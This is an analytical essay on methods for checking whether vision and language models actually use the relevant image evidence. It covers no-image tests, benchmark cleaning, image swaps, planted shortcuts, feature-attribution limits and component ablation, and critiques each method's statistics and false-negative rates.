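Benchmark designers often look for questions that don't need the image by asking a model to guess without it. The mirage experiment suggests that this screening misses some of those questions. Researchers tested GPT-5.1 on three benchmarks without the images. In one condition, they left out the image without comment. In the other, they told the model that the image had been removed and asked for a best guess with a reason. Accuracy was lower on all three benchmarks when they asked the model to guess.

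On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 did better without the warning in 23 subjects, worse in 5 and equally well in 2. If the warning made no difference and the subjects were independent, a split favouring the unwarned condition at least this strongly would occur about once in 2,200 experiments.

This difference matters more than the high scores for counting missed cases. Suppose a model answers 48 of 100 questions correctly when it isn't told that the image is missing, and 40 when it is told to guess. If the designers remove only the 40 questions it answered when told to guess, they will keep at least 8 that it could answer without the image, and will treat correct answers to those as evidence of vision. The number could be much higher than 8, because the 40 questions need not all be among the 48.

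The researchers propose that the models operate in two modes, and that an unwarned model behaves as if it had seen an image, drawing on associations that it does not use when guessing openly. This is plausible, but the evidence comes only from one model's answers, and the request for a reason may have contributed to the difference. A third condition, with the request but without the warning, would help separate the effect of the request from that of the warning.

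When tested without images, Gemini 3 Pro scored higher if its instructions named the benchmark, perhaps because its training data included some of the questions. A tester who leaves out the name may therefore miss some questions the model can answer without the images.

### What B-Clean can and cannot remove

The same researchers proposed a method for cleaning existing benchmarks, called B-Clean. Each model first answers every question without the image and without being warned that it is missing. The tester then deletes every question that any model answered correctly and compares the models on the rest, with the images included. The tester can also train a text-only model on the benchmark's patterns and delete the questions it can answer, but the researchers did not do this for their reported results.

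They applied B-Clean to three benchmarks with three models. These are the figures for GPT-5.1:

| Benchmark | Accuracy with images | Accuracy without images | Questions kept | Accuracy on kept questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 61.5% | 43.8% | 240 of 1,042 | 15.4% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 65.5% | 43.9% | 514 of 2,000 | 41.1% |
| MMMU-Pro | 76.0% | 47.9% | 428 of 1,730 | 67.1% |

The cleaning removed about three quarters of each benchmark, but luck alone could account for a large part of the deletions on MMMU-Pro. If three models guess at random among four options, at least one will be right on 1 − (3/4)³, or 58%, of the questions. The deletions therefore don't show that three quarters of the questions give away their answers.

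The low scores on the remaining questions are also hard to interpret. Every model had answered all of these questions incorrectly without the image, so a model that always gave the same answer with and without images would score zero. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on MicroVQA, below the 20% expected from random guessing among five options. This score measures how often the image changed the model's wrong answer to a right one, not its general ability to read microscope images. The researchers warn against treating the new scores as absolute.

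They do think the cleaned benchmarks rank models more fairly, and GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed places on two of the three. But the gaps between the two models after cleaning are small, about 10 questions out of 514 on one benchmark and 5 out of 428 on the other, so chance could explain both reversals.

B-Clean can also keep compromised questions. If the wording of a question gives each of three models an even chance of answering correctly, and their errors are independent, all three will miss it one time in eight and B-Clean will keep it. If the models tend to make the same mistakes, B-Clean will keep more such questions. The procedure also doesn't ensure a fair comparison with a fourth model, which may correctly answer questions that the first three missed without the relevant evidence.

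Most importantly, the filter removes only questions that a model can answer with no image at all. It keeps questions that require the image but can be answered from an irrelevant part of it, such as the water around a duck or the edges of an X-ray. Conversely, deleting a question does not show that a model ignored the image when it had one, because the image may also have contained enough information to answer the question.

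### Newer models and newer benchmarks

Questions that people write with this problem in mind can reveal much less about their answers. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) collected 522 questions about what images and videos imply, such as whether a car will fit into a gap. Models have to answer in their own words, which makes lucky guesses rarer. GPT-6 Astra, the best of 25 models, scored 53.6% with the images and videos but only 6.6% without them. Without them, it passed only 4 of the 522 questions on all three attempts.

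Models can still answer many questions in other collections without seeing the image. Ahmed and colleagues tested five commercial models on questions from ten domains, including X-rays, documents and video frames. At least one model was right without the image on 46% of the questions. The gain in accuracy from seeing the image ranged from about 1 percentage point in one domain to 77 in another, so a single average would hide how much the gain depends on the domain.

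A large drop without the image can also be misleading, because developers can train models to notice that an image is missing. Ahmed and colleagues trained ten open models to decline when the image is blank or does not match the question. The training reduced the share of such inputs that received mirage answers from 45–88% to 3–18%, depending on the model and the training run. However, in four runs of one model, it also led the model to decline 3.5–25% of questions whose images were intact and matched the question.

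Mirages on blank images disappeared, and most of those that remained occurred on genuine images of the right kind but the wrong subject, such as another patient's X-ray. A test with only blank images would have given these models a perfect score and missed every remaining mirage. *Learning to Look* (2026) describes another training method that reduced false claims to see a missing image from 31.2% to 0.8%. The paper lists the same limitation, that a model that notices when an image is missing does not necessarily use a real one faithfully.

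### Swapping the image instead of removing it

Even when a model has had no special training, the result of a removal test depends on what the model answers by default. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked eight systems yes-or-no questions about X-rays. When they replaced the X-ray with random noise, three of the multimodal models answered "no" to every question about whether a finding was present, or declined to answer. These models lost their correct "yes" answers but kept most of their correct "no" answers, regardless of what they had used to produce them.

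Lotfinia and colleagues replaced each X-ray with another patient's and kept the question the same. A same-label swap left the correct answer unchanged, and an opposite-label swap reversed it. A model that uses the relevant evidence should change its answer much more often after an opposite-label swap. The researchers measured the share of the model's correct answers that changed after opposite-label swaps, minus the share that changed after same-label swaps.

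For Gemma-4-26B, the two shares were 54% and 22%, a difference of about 31 points when compared on the same cases. For Mistral-Small-4-119B, they were 15.0% and 13.6%. Mistral's answers do change with the image, so someone who checked only for changed answers would have concluded that it uses the X-ray, but the changes have almost nothing to do with the finding. A third model, LLaVA-Med-7B, answered "yes" to everything, so its answers never changed.

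The accuracy scores had not shown these differences. A language model that saw only the questions scored 55.3% overall, higher than two of the multimodal systems did. It scored 91.8% on the questions for which every finding was present, where always answering "yes" would have scored 100%.

Swapping in another patient's X-ray avoids blank images, so it better tests whether a model uses the image at all. But it does not show whether the model relies on the lungs, because the new X-ray also has different edges, a different heart and possibly different hospital markings. A model that recognizes sick patients by the equipment around them could pass the test.

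### Removing only part of the image

The experiment by Lan and colleagues shows most clearly the difference between using an image and using the right part of it. Without an image, the seven models they tested answered questions about whether an object was present with 50–57% accuracy on the main benchmark, which is close to chance. By that test, all seven depend on the image. Yet when the researchers blacked out only the object, most of the "yes" answers remained.

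In a stronger test, Lan and colleagues replaced the objects with unrelated ones. The right answer was now always "no", but the six models they tested still answered "yes" for 27% to 63% of the pictures. The rest of the scene was apparently enough to produce a "yes". The no-image test cannot detect this kind of reliance, because it removes the scene along with the object.

Removing a region raises the problem of default answers again. In 452 X-rays, Lotfinia and colleagues blacked out the area a radiologist had marked as showing the finding. This changed 30% of Gemma's correct answers, compared with 3% when they blacked out an area of the same size in a corner and about 10% when they blacked out a similar part of the chest. The gap suggests that Gemma uses the marked area for some of its answers.

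One system, which receives only the X-ray and no question text, changed just 6% of its correct answers when the marked area was removed. It may have used a shortcut elsewhere in the image, or the disease may have left real signs outside the marked area. The system also answered "yes" to 77% of the questions when the X-ray was random noise, so it may lean towards "yes", which was the right answer for all 452 images. All three explanations could account for some of the 94% of correct answers that stayed the same. The models' confidence did not help sort these answers, because it was no higher for correct answers that depended on the marked area.

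Blurring the relevant area leads to similar uncertainty. Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, found that it left the output of six models nearly unchanged for 40% to 97% of the samples. In these cases, the models' image-processing parts had usually registered the blur. A simple classifier could detect it from the output of those parts 72–79% of the time, while the models' top answer changed for only 2–11% of the samples. Relevant information can therefore be available inside a model without affecting its answer, so *Seeing or Knowing?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests separately whether the information is available and whether it affects the answer. An unchanged answer can also be justified if enough evidence survives the blur, as *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes. For example, a blurred photograph of a duck may still clearly show a duck.

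## Estimating missed cases with planted shortcuts

Researchers can plant a shortcut in a model so that they don't have to guess what it uses, as they do when they remove or replace evidence. They add an artificial clue to the training images of one class, train a model, confirm that it follows the clue, and check whether a detection method finds it. If the method finds the clue in 14 of 20 such models, its measured false-negative rate for that clue is 30%, although with only 20 models the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 54%. Running the method on models trained without the clue shows how often it raises false alarms.

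### A hospital tag, a stripe and a blur

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, used this design to resolve conflicting results. Explanation methods had exposed some shortcuts, such as a network's use of snow in the background to recognize wolves, but in other experiments people struggled to find such faults with the same kinds of explanation. In the successful cases, the researchers had often known or suspected the shortcut beforehand. Adebayo and colleagues asked whether the methods also help someone who doesn't know what to look for, such as an engineer who receives a network for knee X-rays and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital's tag.

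They used hand X-rays in five age groups, knee X-rays in five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They planted one of three signals in each collection: a tag with the letters "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, or a blur over the background. Only one class in each collection received the signal, such as the pre-puberty group in the hand X-rays.

A network may ignore a signal even if it saw it in training, so Adebayo and colleagues measured reliance with a spurious score:

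spurious score = P( f(x + signal) = j | f(x) ≠ j ).

Here x is a picture without the signal, f(x) is the label the model gives it, and j is the class that carried the signal in training. Suppose a model assigns 1,000 untagged hand X-rays to age groups other than "pre-puberty", and adding the tag changes the label to "pre-puberty" for 900 of them. Its score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues call a model spurious if its score is above 0.85 for one of the signals, and normal if its score is below 0.1 for all three signals and every class.

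A high score means that the signal alone is usually enough to produce the label. The toy classifiers f = B and f = O or B would both score 1, so we can't tell from the score whether a spurious model has also learned to use the bones. A model of the form f = O and B could almost count as normal. If it predicts "beagle" only for a beagle with a tag, adding the tag changes its prediction only for beagles. With ten equally common breeds, its score is 0.1, which is at the cut-off, although all its "beagle" predictions depend on the tag.

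### Known signals, unknown signals and false alarms

Most of the explanation methods in the experiment were feature attributions, which score each pixel's contribution to a prediction and show the scores as a heat map. Adebayo and colleagues compared pairs of heat maps.

| Measure | Heat maps compared | A high value suggests that |
|---|---|---|
| Known signal (K-SSD) | Spurious model on pictures with the signal; an ideal map that marks only the signal | the method points to the signal |
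| Unknown signal (CCM) | Spurious and normal models, both on pictures without the signal | nothing would alert a user to the shortcut |
| False alarm (FAM) | Spurious and normal models, both on pictures with the signal | a normal model looks as if it used the signal |

They scored each pair with the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. They treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. These are the lowest and highest averages among four ways of computing heat maps:

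| Signal and pictures | Known signal | Unknown signal | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, hands | 0.65–0.81 | 0.35–0.75 | 0.51–0.68 |
| Tag, knees | 0.47–0.76 | 0.32–0.66 | 0.45–0.69 |
| Tag, dogs | 0.71–0.88 | 0.39–0.64 | 0.59–0.73 |
| Blur, hands | 0.13–0.21 | 0.24–0.64 | 0.47–0.51 |
| Blur, knees | 0.13–0.31 | 0.22–0.67 | 0.33–0.58 |
| Blur, dogs | 0.29–0.35 | 0.33–0.71 | 0.47–0.73 |

The heat maps of spurious models marked the tag fairly well when the picture contained one, but they hardly marked the blur. The result for the blur is less certain, because another table in the paper's appendix gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same measure on blurred hand X-rays, with no explanation of the difference. The ideal map is also correct only if the model used no evidence besides the signal. If a model used both the bones and the tag, an accurate heat map would mark both and score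 lower.

A highlighted tag is weak evidence of a shortcut, because the heat maps of normal models highlighted it too. On the dog photographs, the normal models' heat maps scored 0.73 to 0.81 for similarity to the ideal map, almost as high as those of the spurious models. With plain gradients, the simplest method, the normal models scored higher than the spurious ones, at 0.76 compared with 0.71.

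Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the middle column that the methods do not reveal a tag the user doesn't know about, but the numbers support this less clearly than the text suggests. A high value would mean that spurious and normal models produce similar heat maps, yet three of the four methods scored only 0.32 to 0.42 for the tag, which is weak or barely more than weak similarity. The heat maps therefore differed between the two kinds of model. Two normal models trained from different random starting values might differ just as much, but the paper does not give that comparison. A difference also might not lead a user to the tag. These figures are not detection rates, so we can't tell from a similarity of 0.4 how often anyone would notice a problem.

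Two other kinds of explanation also depended on knowing the signal. Concept activation measures how strongly a model's prediction of a class depends on a concept, such as the wrist, which the user illustrates with example pictures. When the researchers tested for each signal directly, it detected the tag and the stripe but not the blur. When they tested only parts of the hand, it gave similar results for spurious and normal models. An automatic variant, which finds concepts by cutting pictures into segments, isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples, and the segmentation did not work for the stripe or the blur. Influence functions, which rank training pictures by their effect on a prediction, identified the tagged pictures only if the user started from a picture with a tag.

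### Two hundred people judge the models

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half had trained a model before. The researchers warned one group about possible spurious signals and told the other group nothing. These were the median answers:

| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, no warning | Spurious model, warning |
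|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Participants clearly rejected the spurious model with only one method, concept activations, and only when they had been warned. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods helped people find a signal they did not know about.

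The explanations may still have had some effect. Unwarned participants gave the spurious model a median rating of 3 with each of the three kinds of explanation and 4 without one, and the paper marks the three lower results as statistically significant. But people can give a lower rating because a heat map looks strange, without working out that the model relies on a tag. The ratings therefore do not show what share of participants found the shortcut, which is needed to calculate a false-negative rate.

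### Information that people cannot read

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replaced the human judge with a program that predicts from one explanation whether the model is spurious or normal. For each of three clues (a small square, a stripe, and noise over the whole picture), they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal models. They trained the program on explanations from 70 models of each kind and tested it on explanations from the other 30 of each.

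Cardozo and colleagues base their reasoning on information theory. An ideal judge's average penalty for wrong guesses would be 1 − D bits, where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the explanations of spurious and normal models. D is 0 if both kinds of model produce the same explanations equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same one. Real judges do worse than the ideal, so they report the judge's accuracy instead, which is 50% for random guessing.

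| Explanation | Flat shapes | Three-dimensional shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Heat maps | 72–83% | 99–100% |
| Influential training pictures | 80–89% | 68–87% |
| Concepts | 71–74% | 57–72% |

Accuracy was above 50% even for pictures that lacked the clue and came from classes the clue had never marked. For heat maps of such pictures, accuracy was 59–69% with flat shapes and at least 98% with three-dimensional ones. A person would see nothing obviously wrong in these heat maps, so the explanations contained information about shortcuts that people could not read from them. This is consistent with the 200-person study.

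Cardozo and colleagues also showed that the earlier similarity scores are hard to interpret. They created ideal heat maps and heat maps of pure noise. On the measure for unknown signals, the ideal maps scored 0.991 and the noise maps 0.996, although the judge was right 82% of the time with the ideal maps and 51% with the noise maps.

"Unknown" has a rather narrow meaning here, because the judge was trained on 70 models that use the same clue, even if the clue is absent from the picture. The experiment does not test whether a judge trained on squares would detect a model that relies on stripes. To test a single network this way, a hospital would have to guess the shortcut, train dozens of comparison models with it, and train dozens more without it. If the hospital had the clean data to do this, it could use one of the models trained without the shortcut instead.

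Accuracy does not determine the false-negative rate either. With equal numbers of spurious and normal models, accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity. A judge that is right 80% of the time could catch every spurious model and wrongly flag 40% of the normal ones, or flag no normal models and miss 40% of the spurious ones.

### Finding the clue in the training pictures

A heat map of a test picture cannot highlight a clue that the picture doesn't contain. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) therefore looks for the clue in the training data. Bacha and George put a red square in the corner of the training photographs of sheep but not of cows. The resulting network often labelled sheep without the square as cows. For one such photograph, the common heat-map method Grad-CAM highlighted mainly the sheep, so it did not reveal that the network relied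 on the square.

Bacha and George then looked for the training pictures that most influenced this prediction. They measured influence by whether learning from a training picture would adjust the network in the same direction as learning from the test picture. The most influential pictures showed sheep with red squares, and their heat maps highlighted the square. A user might therefore find a clue without a test picture that contains it.

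The sheep experiment is an illustration and doesn't provide a detection rate. In a larger experiment, Bacha and George put a coloured patch on 0% to 100% of the dog pictures in a training set, in 17 steps, and tested the networks on ships with the same patch. As the share of patched dogs rose, the networks labelled more of the ships as dogs, and a growing share of the most strongly highlighted pixels fell inside the patch. However, the test pictures contained the patch, so this experiment doesn't show how well the method works for someone who doesn't know about the patch. Bacha and George also used only five patched ships per step.

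### Skewing the data instead of marking it

Some natural clues, such as a person's sex, have no single location to highlight. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called OSCAR and tests it on training data chosen so that the label nearly coincides with sex, without adding marks to the images. In one set of 10,000 chest X-rays, 9,950 showed either a woman with fluid around the lungs or a man without it. One network trained on this set was right for only about 26% of patients in the group it handled worst, which suggests that it relied heavily on sex.

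OSCAR compares the suspect network with two others, one trained for the same task on balanced data and one trained to recognize sex. It divides the pictures into regions and ranks them by their importance to each network. It then removes the part of the ranking that the balanced network can explain and correlates what is left:

ρ = corr(e_suspect, e_sex),

where each e is the difference between a network's actual ranks and the ranks predicted from the balanced network. A high ρ means that the suspect network has shifted its attention towards regions that help to recognize sex. The values were 0.76–0.92 for chest X-rays, 0.85–0.97 for photographs of faces in which hair colour went along with gender, and 0.89 for brain scans. They fell as the researchers made the training data more balanced, reaching about zero for chest X-rays and negative values for faces.

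Achara and colleagues do not report how often OSCAR would give the right verdict on new networks, so these correlations cannot be converted into a false-negative rate. The user also has to name the attribute in advance, so OSCAR tests only for known signals, including ones people cannot see in the picture.

The experiment does show why detecting information about a clue is not enough. A simple classifier could read a patient's sex from the internal features of the skewed chest X-ray network with an AUC of 0.92, and from those of the balanced network with an AUC of 0.91. A test that flagged any network containing information about sex would have flagged both, although the balanced network treated the groups much more equally.

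### Recovering shortcuts that researchers already know

Another source of ground truth is a natural shortcut that earlier research has established. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) takes this approach with text classifiers. A language model reads training examples and proposes suspicious patterns as short pieces of code. UNMASK keeps the patterns that are statistically associated with a label. A language model then edits each pattern out of some examples without changing the right answer, and UNMASK measures how much the classifier's probability for the associated label falls.

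On natural language inference, UNMASK recovered all three previously documented kinds of shortcut: words shared by premise and hypothesis, negation in the hypothesis, and unequal length. In one test, removing an overlap of more than two words lowered the probability of "entailment" by 15 percentage points. In a collection of online comments, UNMASK recovered six of the eight demographic groups that annotators had labelled, missing "male" and "female". A simpler method that ranks single words recovered none of the eight.

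These results come closer to detection rates than anything in the experiments on explanations, but the samples are tiny. If we treat the cases as random draws, three out of three is compatible with a true rate as low as 29%, and six out of eight with anything from 35% to 97%. The two missing groups are false negatives only if the classifiers relied on them. The three language shortcuts are well known, and GPT-4o, which proposed the patterns, was probably trained on descriptions of them. It may do worse with shortcuts nobody has described.

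UNMASK can also give false negatives for individual patterns. The pattern with the strongest link to a label combined a word like "always" in the premise with one like "never" in the hypothesis. Removing it lowered the probability of "contradiction" by an average of 7.4 points, more than for two patterns that UNMASK classed as used by the BERT classifier. But only 27 edited examples were available, and the drop was not statistically significant, so UNMASK classed the pattern as unused. Ravuru and Srivastava estimate a 34% chance of detecting an effect of that size, but I calculate only about 15% at the stricter threshold they list for this step. They still think the classifiers probably do not use the pattern. I don't think the data can support that, because the test would usually miss an effect of this size.

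UNMASK also cannot find a shortcut that doesn't fit into a short piece of code, such as a topic or a writing style.

### From planted shortcuts to natural ones

A measured detection rate applies only to the kind of shortcut that the researchers planted. MR-1 can catch a classifier that relies on a mark in the corner, but it misses the shark classifier, which relies on the water all around the object. If the patch had no effect, researchers would measure MR-1's sensitivity as near 100% with corner tags and near zero with a blue tint throughout the background.

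If a method detects a share s_k of shortcuts of kind k, and this kind makes up a share w_k of all natural shortcuts, its overall sensitivity is

s = Σ w_k · s_k, summed over all kinds k.

A method that finds 90% of tag-like clues and 20% of diffuse ones has an overall sensitivity of 69% if tag-like clues make up 70% of natural shortcuts and diffuse clues make up the rest, but only 27% if tag-like clues make up 10%. Planting shortcuts can provide the detection rate for each kind planted, but not how common each kind is among natural shortcuts. It also provides no detection rate for kinds that nobody thought to plant.

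Planted clues are also often stronger than natural ones. Adebayo and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.85, so they studied models that nearly always follow the signal. Their comparison leaves out a classifier that gets half its evidence from the pond, which might score 0.4. In Bacha and George's experiment, the networks could still recognize dogs without the patch until nearly all the dogs in training had one, so most of the networks had presumably learned something about dogs too. A method's success with a dominant clue is little evidence of how it handles models that use both the clue and the object.

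Many planted clues are also confined to one place. Achara and colleagues found that gender clues in faces were concentrated in areas such as the lower face, while sex clues in chest X-rays were spread out. When they reduced the influence of the regions OSCAR had identified, one network's accuracy on its worst group rose from 21% to 75% for faces but only from 26% to 30% for chest X-rays. Fluid around the lungs does not always appear in the same place, which may also explain some of the gap. Some natural clues are easier to find than planted ones, though. In a heat map, a person can easily recognize the snow behind a wolf but may not notice a planted blur.

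The false-alarm rate has a similar weakness, because researchers know only that a "normal" model is free of the signals they tried. Adebayo and colleagues mention a hip-fracture network that relied on the type of scanner. If their normal models for hand X-rays had a shortcut of this kind and a method detected it, the experiment would count a correct alarm as false. Comparing the normal models with the spurious ones would not reveal this natural shortcut if both had it.

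Testers could plant clues that are more like natural ones, for example by training on photographs in which 90% of the ducks but only 10% of the hens are on ponds. The measured rate would then probably be closer to the one they need, but it would be harder to confirm that the model uses the clue. When testers paste a tag into an X-ray, they know exactly what has changed, so the spurious score is easy to compute. To put a hen on a pond, they have to replace the lawn around it, and the new background can affect the prediction in ways unrelated to the pond.

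## Whether explanations of a model can settle what it used

Planting a tag gives researchers ground truth about an artificial clue. For an ordinary photograph, they could instead examine the classifier itself, since they can inspect every number it computes. If an explanation could reliably show whether a "duck" prediction used the pond, a tester could apply it to a sample of unflagged predictions and count how many the original test missed.

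### Scores near zero

Feature attributions, which produced the heat maps in the experiments with planted tags, seem suited to showing what a model used. People commonly read a score near zero as a sign that the model did not use that part of the picture. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) describes how practitioners act on this reading by averaging the size of each feature's scores over many inputs and discarding the features with small averages.

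SHAP, the method in that title, uses a rule from game theory called the Shapley value. It adds the parts of a picture one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change that each part makes. With only a duck and a pond there are two orders, so the pond's score is

φ(pond) = ½[f(0, 1) − f(0, 0)] + ½[f(1, 1) − f(1, 0)],

where f is now the probability of "duck", and the two numbers in brackets again stand for the duck and the pond. The toy classifier that needs only one of them (f = O or B) gives the pond a score of ½ and the duck a score of ½. SHAP therefore detects this overdetermined prediction, which removing one part at a time does not.

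But a feature that scores zero can have a large effect, because its positive and negative contributions can cancel (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026, *Null importance*). Suppose a classifier gives "duck" a probability of 0.1 for a blank picture, 0.4 for the pond alone, 0.9 for the duck alone and 0.6 for both. Adding the pond to the blank picture raises the probability by 0.3. Adding it to the duck lowers the probability by 0.3, perhaps because a bird on water might also be a swan. These contributions cancel, so the pond's score is zero.

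*InstaSHAP* (2025) gives an example in which nothing cancels. For the function cos(2πx₁) + sin(2πx₂), with both inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1, the score of x₁ is cos(2πx₁). This score is zero at x₁ = 0.25, where the function responds most steeply to x₁. The paper treats concluding from this zero that x₁ doesn't matter as the reader's mistake rather than a fault in the method. Finding out whether a feature matters in general requires checking whether its score is zero for all inputs, not just one.

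That advice works for the cosine but not for the pond. If every photograph in a collection shows a duck on a pond and the classifier treats them alike, the pond's score is zero in every one. The advice also concerns the model as a whole, whereas a tester counting false negatives needs to know about individual predictions.

Raskutti and colleagues argue that "irrelevant" has several meanings and that each method can establish irrelevance in only some of these senses. A feature may have no effect on the model's output anywhere, no effect within some neighbourhood of an input, or a gradient of zero at that input. For smooth models, the first implies the second and the second implies the third, but not the other way round. A feature may also be statistically irrelevant, adding no information about the label once the other features are known, even if a particular model uses it.

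These meanings can differ greatly, as they do for the saturated classifier from earlier, which adds points for a duck and a pond. For the full photograph, the gradient for the pond is about 0.00005, so fading the pond slightly would change almost nothing. Yet the duck and the pond together account for nearly the whole prediction.

### A theorem about what scores can show

Interpreting the scores more cleverly does not solve the problem. In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove that a large family of methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model behaves near an input. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's gradients along a path from a baseline picture to the real one.

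Methods in this family have two properties. Completeness means that the scores for an input x add up to the difference between the model's output for x and its average output over a set of baseline inputs:

Σ φ_j = f(x) − average of f(baseline), summed over all features j.

Linearity means that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score is what it would be if its own function were the whole model. This sounds desirable because it keeps unrelated features from affecting each other's scores. It also sounds desirable for the scores to account for the entire output.

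The theorem also assumes that the baselines include some inputs outside the neighbourhood the tester is asking about, and that the class of possible models is rich enough that a model's behaviour inside the neighbourhood does not determine its behaviour outside. Neural networks easily satisfy the second assumption.

Now consider any rule that looks at the scores and decides whether the model responds to a feature within the neighbourhood. Statisticians would call a wrong report of a response a type I error and a missed response a type II error. The theorem measures both in the worst case. Sensitivity is the rule's lowest chance of reporting a response among all models that have one, and specificity is its lowest chance of reporting none among all models without one. Then

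specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A tester who ignores the model and reports a response 30% of the time has 30% sensitivity and 70% specificity, which already reaches this limit.

The proof works by finding two models that behave differently near the input but receive the same score. An example with one feature shows how. The feature is the share of a photograph that water covers, which is 50% in the input photograph, and the question is whether the output changes when the share varies between 25% and 75%. The baselines are five pictures with different amounts of water. Because there is only one feature, completeness requires its score to equal the output for the input photograph minus the average output for the baselines. The table gives the probability of "duck" for four invented models.

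| Model | 0% | 25% | 50% (photograph) | 75% | 100% | Average | Score | Responds between 25% and 75%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | no |
| B | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0 | yes |
| C | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | no |
| D | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | yes |

Model A ignores the water and model B depends on it throughout, but both have a score of zero. A score above zero is no more informative, because C and D share a score of 0.1. Any rule that uses only the score must report a response with the same probability, p, for both. Its sensitivity is at most p because D does respond, and its specificity is at most 1 − p because C does not. The two therefore sum to at most 1. For models with many features, Bilodeau and colleagues use linearity to apply the same construction to one feature at a time.

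### How much the theorem rules out

Attribution scores can still be useful despite the theorem. It covers the worst case, and the models that researchers train may behave better than the ones in the proof. It also depends on the score measuring something other than what the tester wants to know. Suppose that the tester wants to know what happens when all the water disappears, and uses a picture without water as the only baseline. With one feature and one baseline, attribution is the same calculation as the removal test, so A, B, C and D score 0, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, the exact effects of removing the water.

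The theorem doesn't apply to gradients, for a related reason. A gradient is, by definition, a correct measure of how fast the output changes for a tiny change in the input. But a tester who wants to know whether the model would still label a duck "duck" on a lawn needs to know the effect of a larger change.

Bilodeau and colleagues propose testing for the behaviour directly instead of using the scores. Once a tester has stated exactly which behaviour matters, they can run the model on many altered inputs and look for it. The formal version of this method also requires a Lipschitz bound, which limits how quickly the output can change. Suppose the output can change by at most 0.02 for each percentage point of water in the picture. If the tester uses 20 pictures with evenly spaced shares of water, every possible share is within 2.5 points of a tested one, so its output is within 0.05 of a tested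 output.

This takes much more computation when several features can change together. With twenty values per feature, two features have 400 combinations and ten have about 10 trillion. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features, and a picture has many thousands of pixels. A useful Lipschitz bound is also hard to obtain for a large network.

A tester can save computation by treating the whole background as one feature and trying a few replacements, as Tian and colleagues did, but then faces all the earlier questions about which replacements to choose. Repeated queries are more transparent than a score in one respect, because the tester has to write down which changes count.

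### Information that is present but unused

Another approach is to examine what the network computes between the picture and the answer. A neural network works in layers, and the numbers each layer passes on are its activations. Researchers often train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property from the activations. If a probe can tell pictures with ponds from pictures without them, the activations contain information about ponds.

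But the network may not use the information it encodes. A classifier might compute two internal numbers, one for how duck-like the object is and one for how much water is in the image. If its answer depends only on the first, a probe can still read the amount of water perfectly from the second, even though changing that number would never change the answer. Similarly, in Achara and colleagues' chest X-ray networks, discussed earlier, sex was almost equally readable whether or not the network relied on it.

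Language models provide more direct evidence because researchers can intervene on single components. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) studied four models that judge whether statements are true or false. The researchers searched the models' weights for components that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, then measured each one's effect on the answer. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the total effect. Some of the other components had no measurable effect and some pushed against the right answer, although their labels looked just as relevant.

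Information in a model may also be short-lived. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines language models in which each layer adds its output to a running total that later layers read. In five of seven model families, layers consistently reversed part of what the previous layer had added. The cosine similarity between the contributions of neighbouring layers, which is 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for exact opposites, averaged about −0.2 and fell as low as −0.4. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer adds candidate features and the next removes those that do not fit. A probe that finds "pond" after one layer may therefore have detected a candidate that the next layer removes.

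These results may not carry over to image classifiers. Patrawala and colleagues cite work showing that layers in vision transformers tended to reinforce each other, and two of the seven families they studied themselves showed no reversal.

### Components that compensate

Researchers switch components off and observe what changes, because reading a network's activations cannot show that the network uses them. A large change is good evidence that the component mattered, but no change is much weaker evidence that it didn't, because other components may take over its role.

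McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured this behaviour in *The Hydra Effect*. They gave a language model with 7 billion parameters 1,209 prompts to complete with a fact, such as the sport that a named athlete plays. For each prompt, they replaced the output of one attention layer, which moves information between words, with its output for a different prompt. A later attention layer then often contributed more to the answer, and some late layers that normally reduce support for the leading answer reduced it less. In the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost support, so a layer that had contributed 10 points would appear to have contributed about 3.

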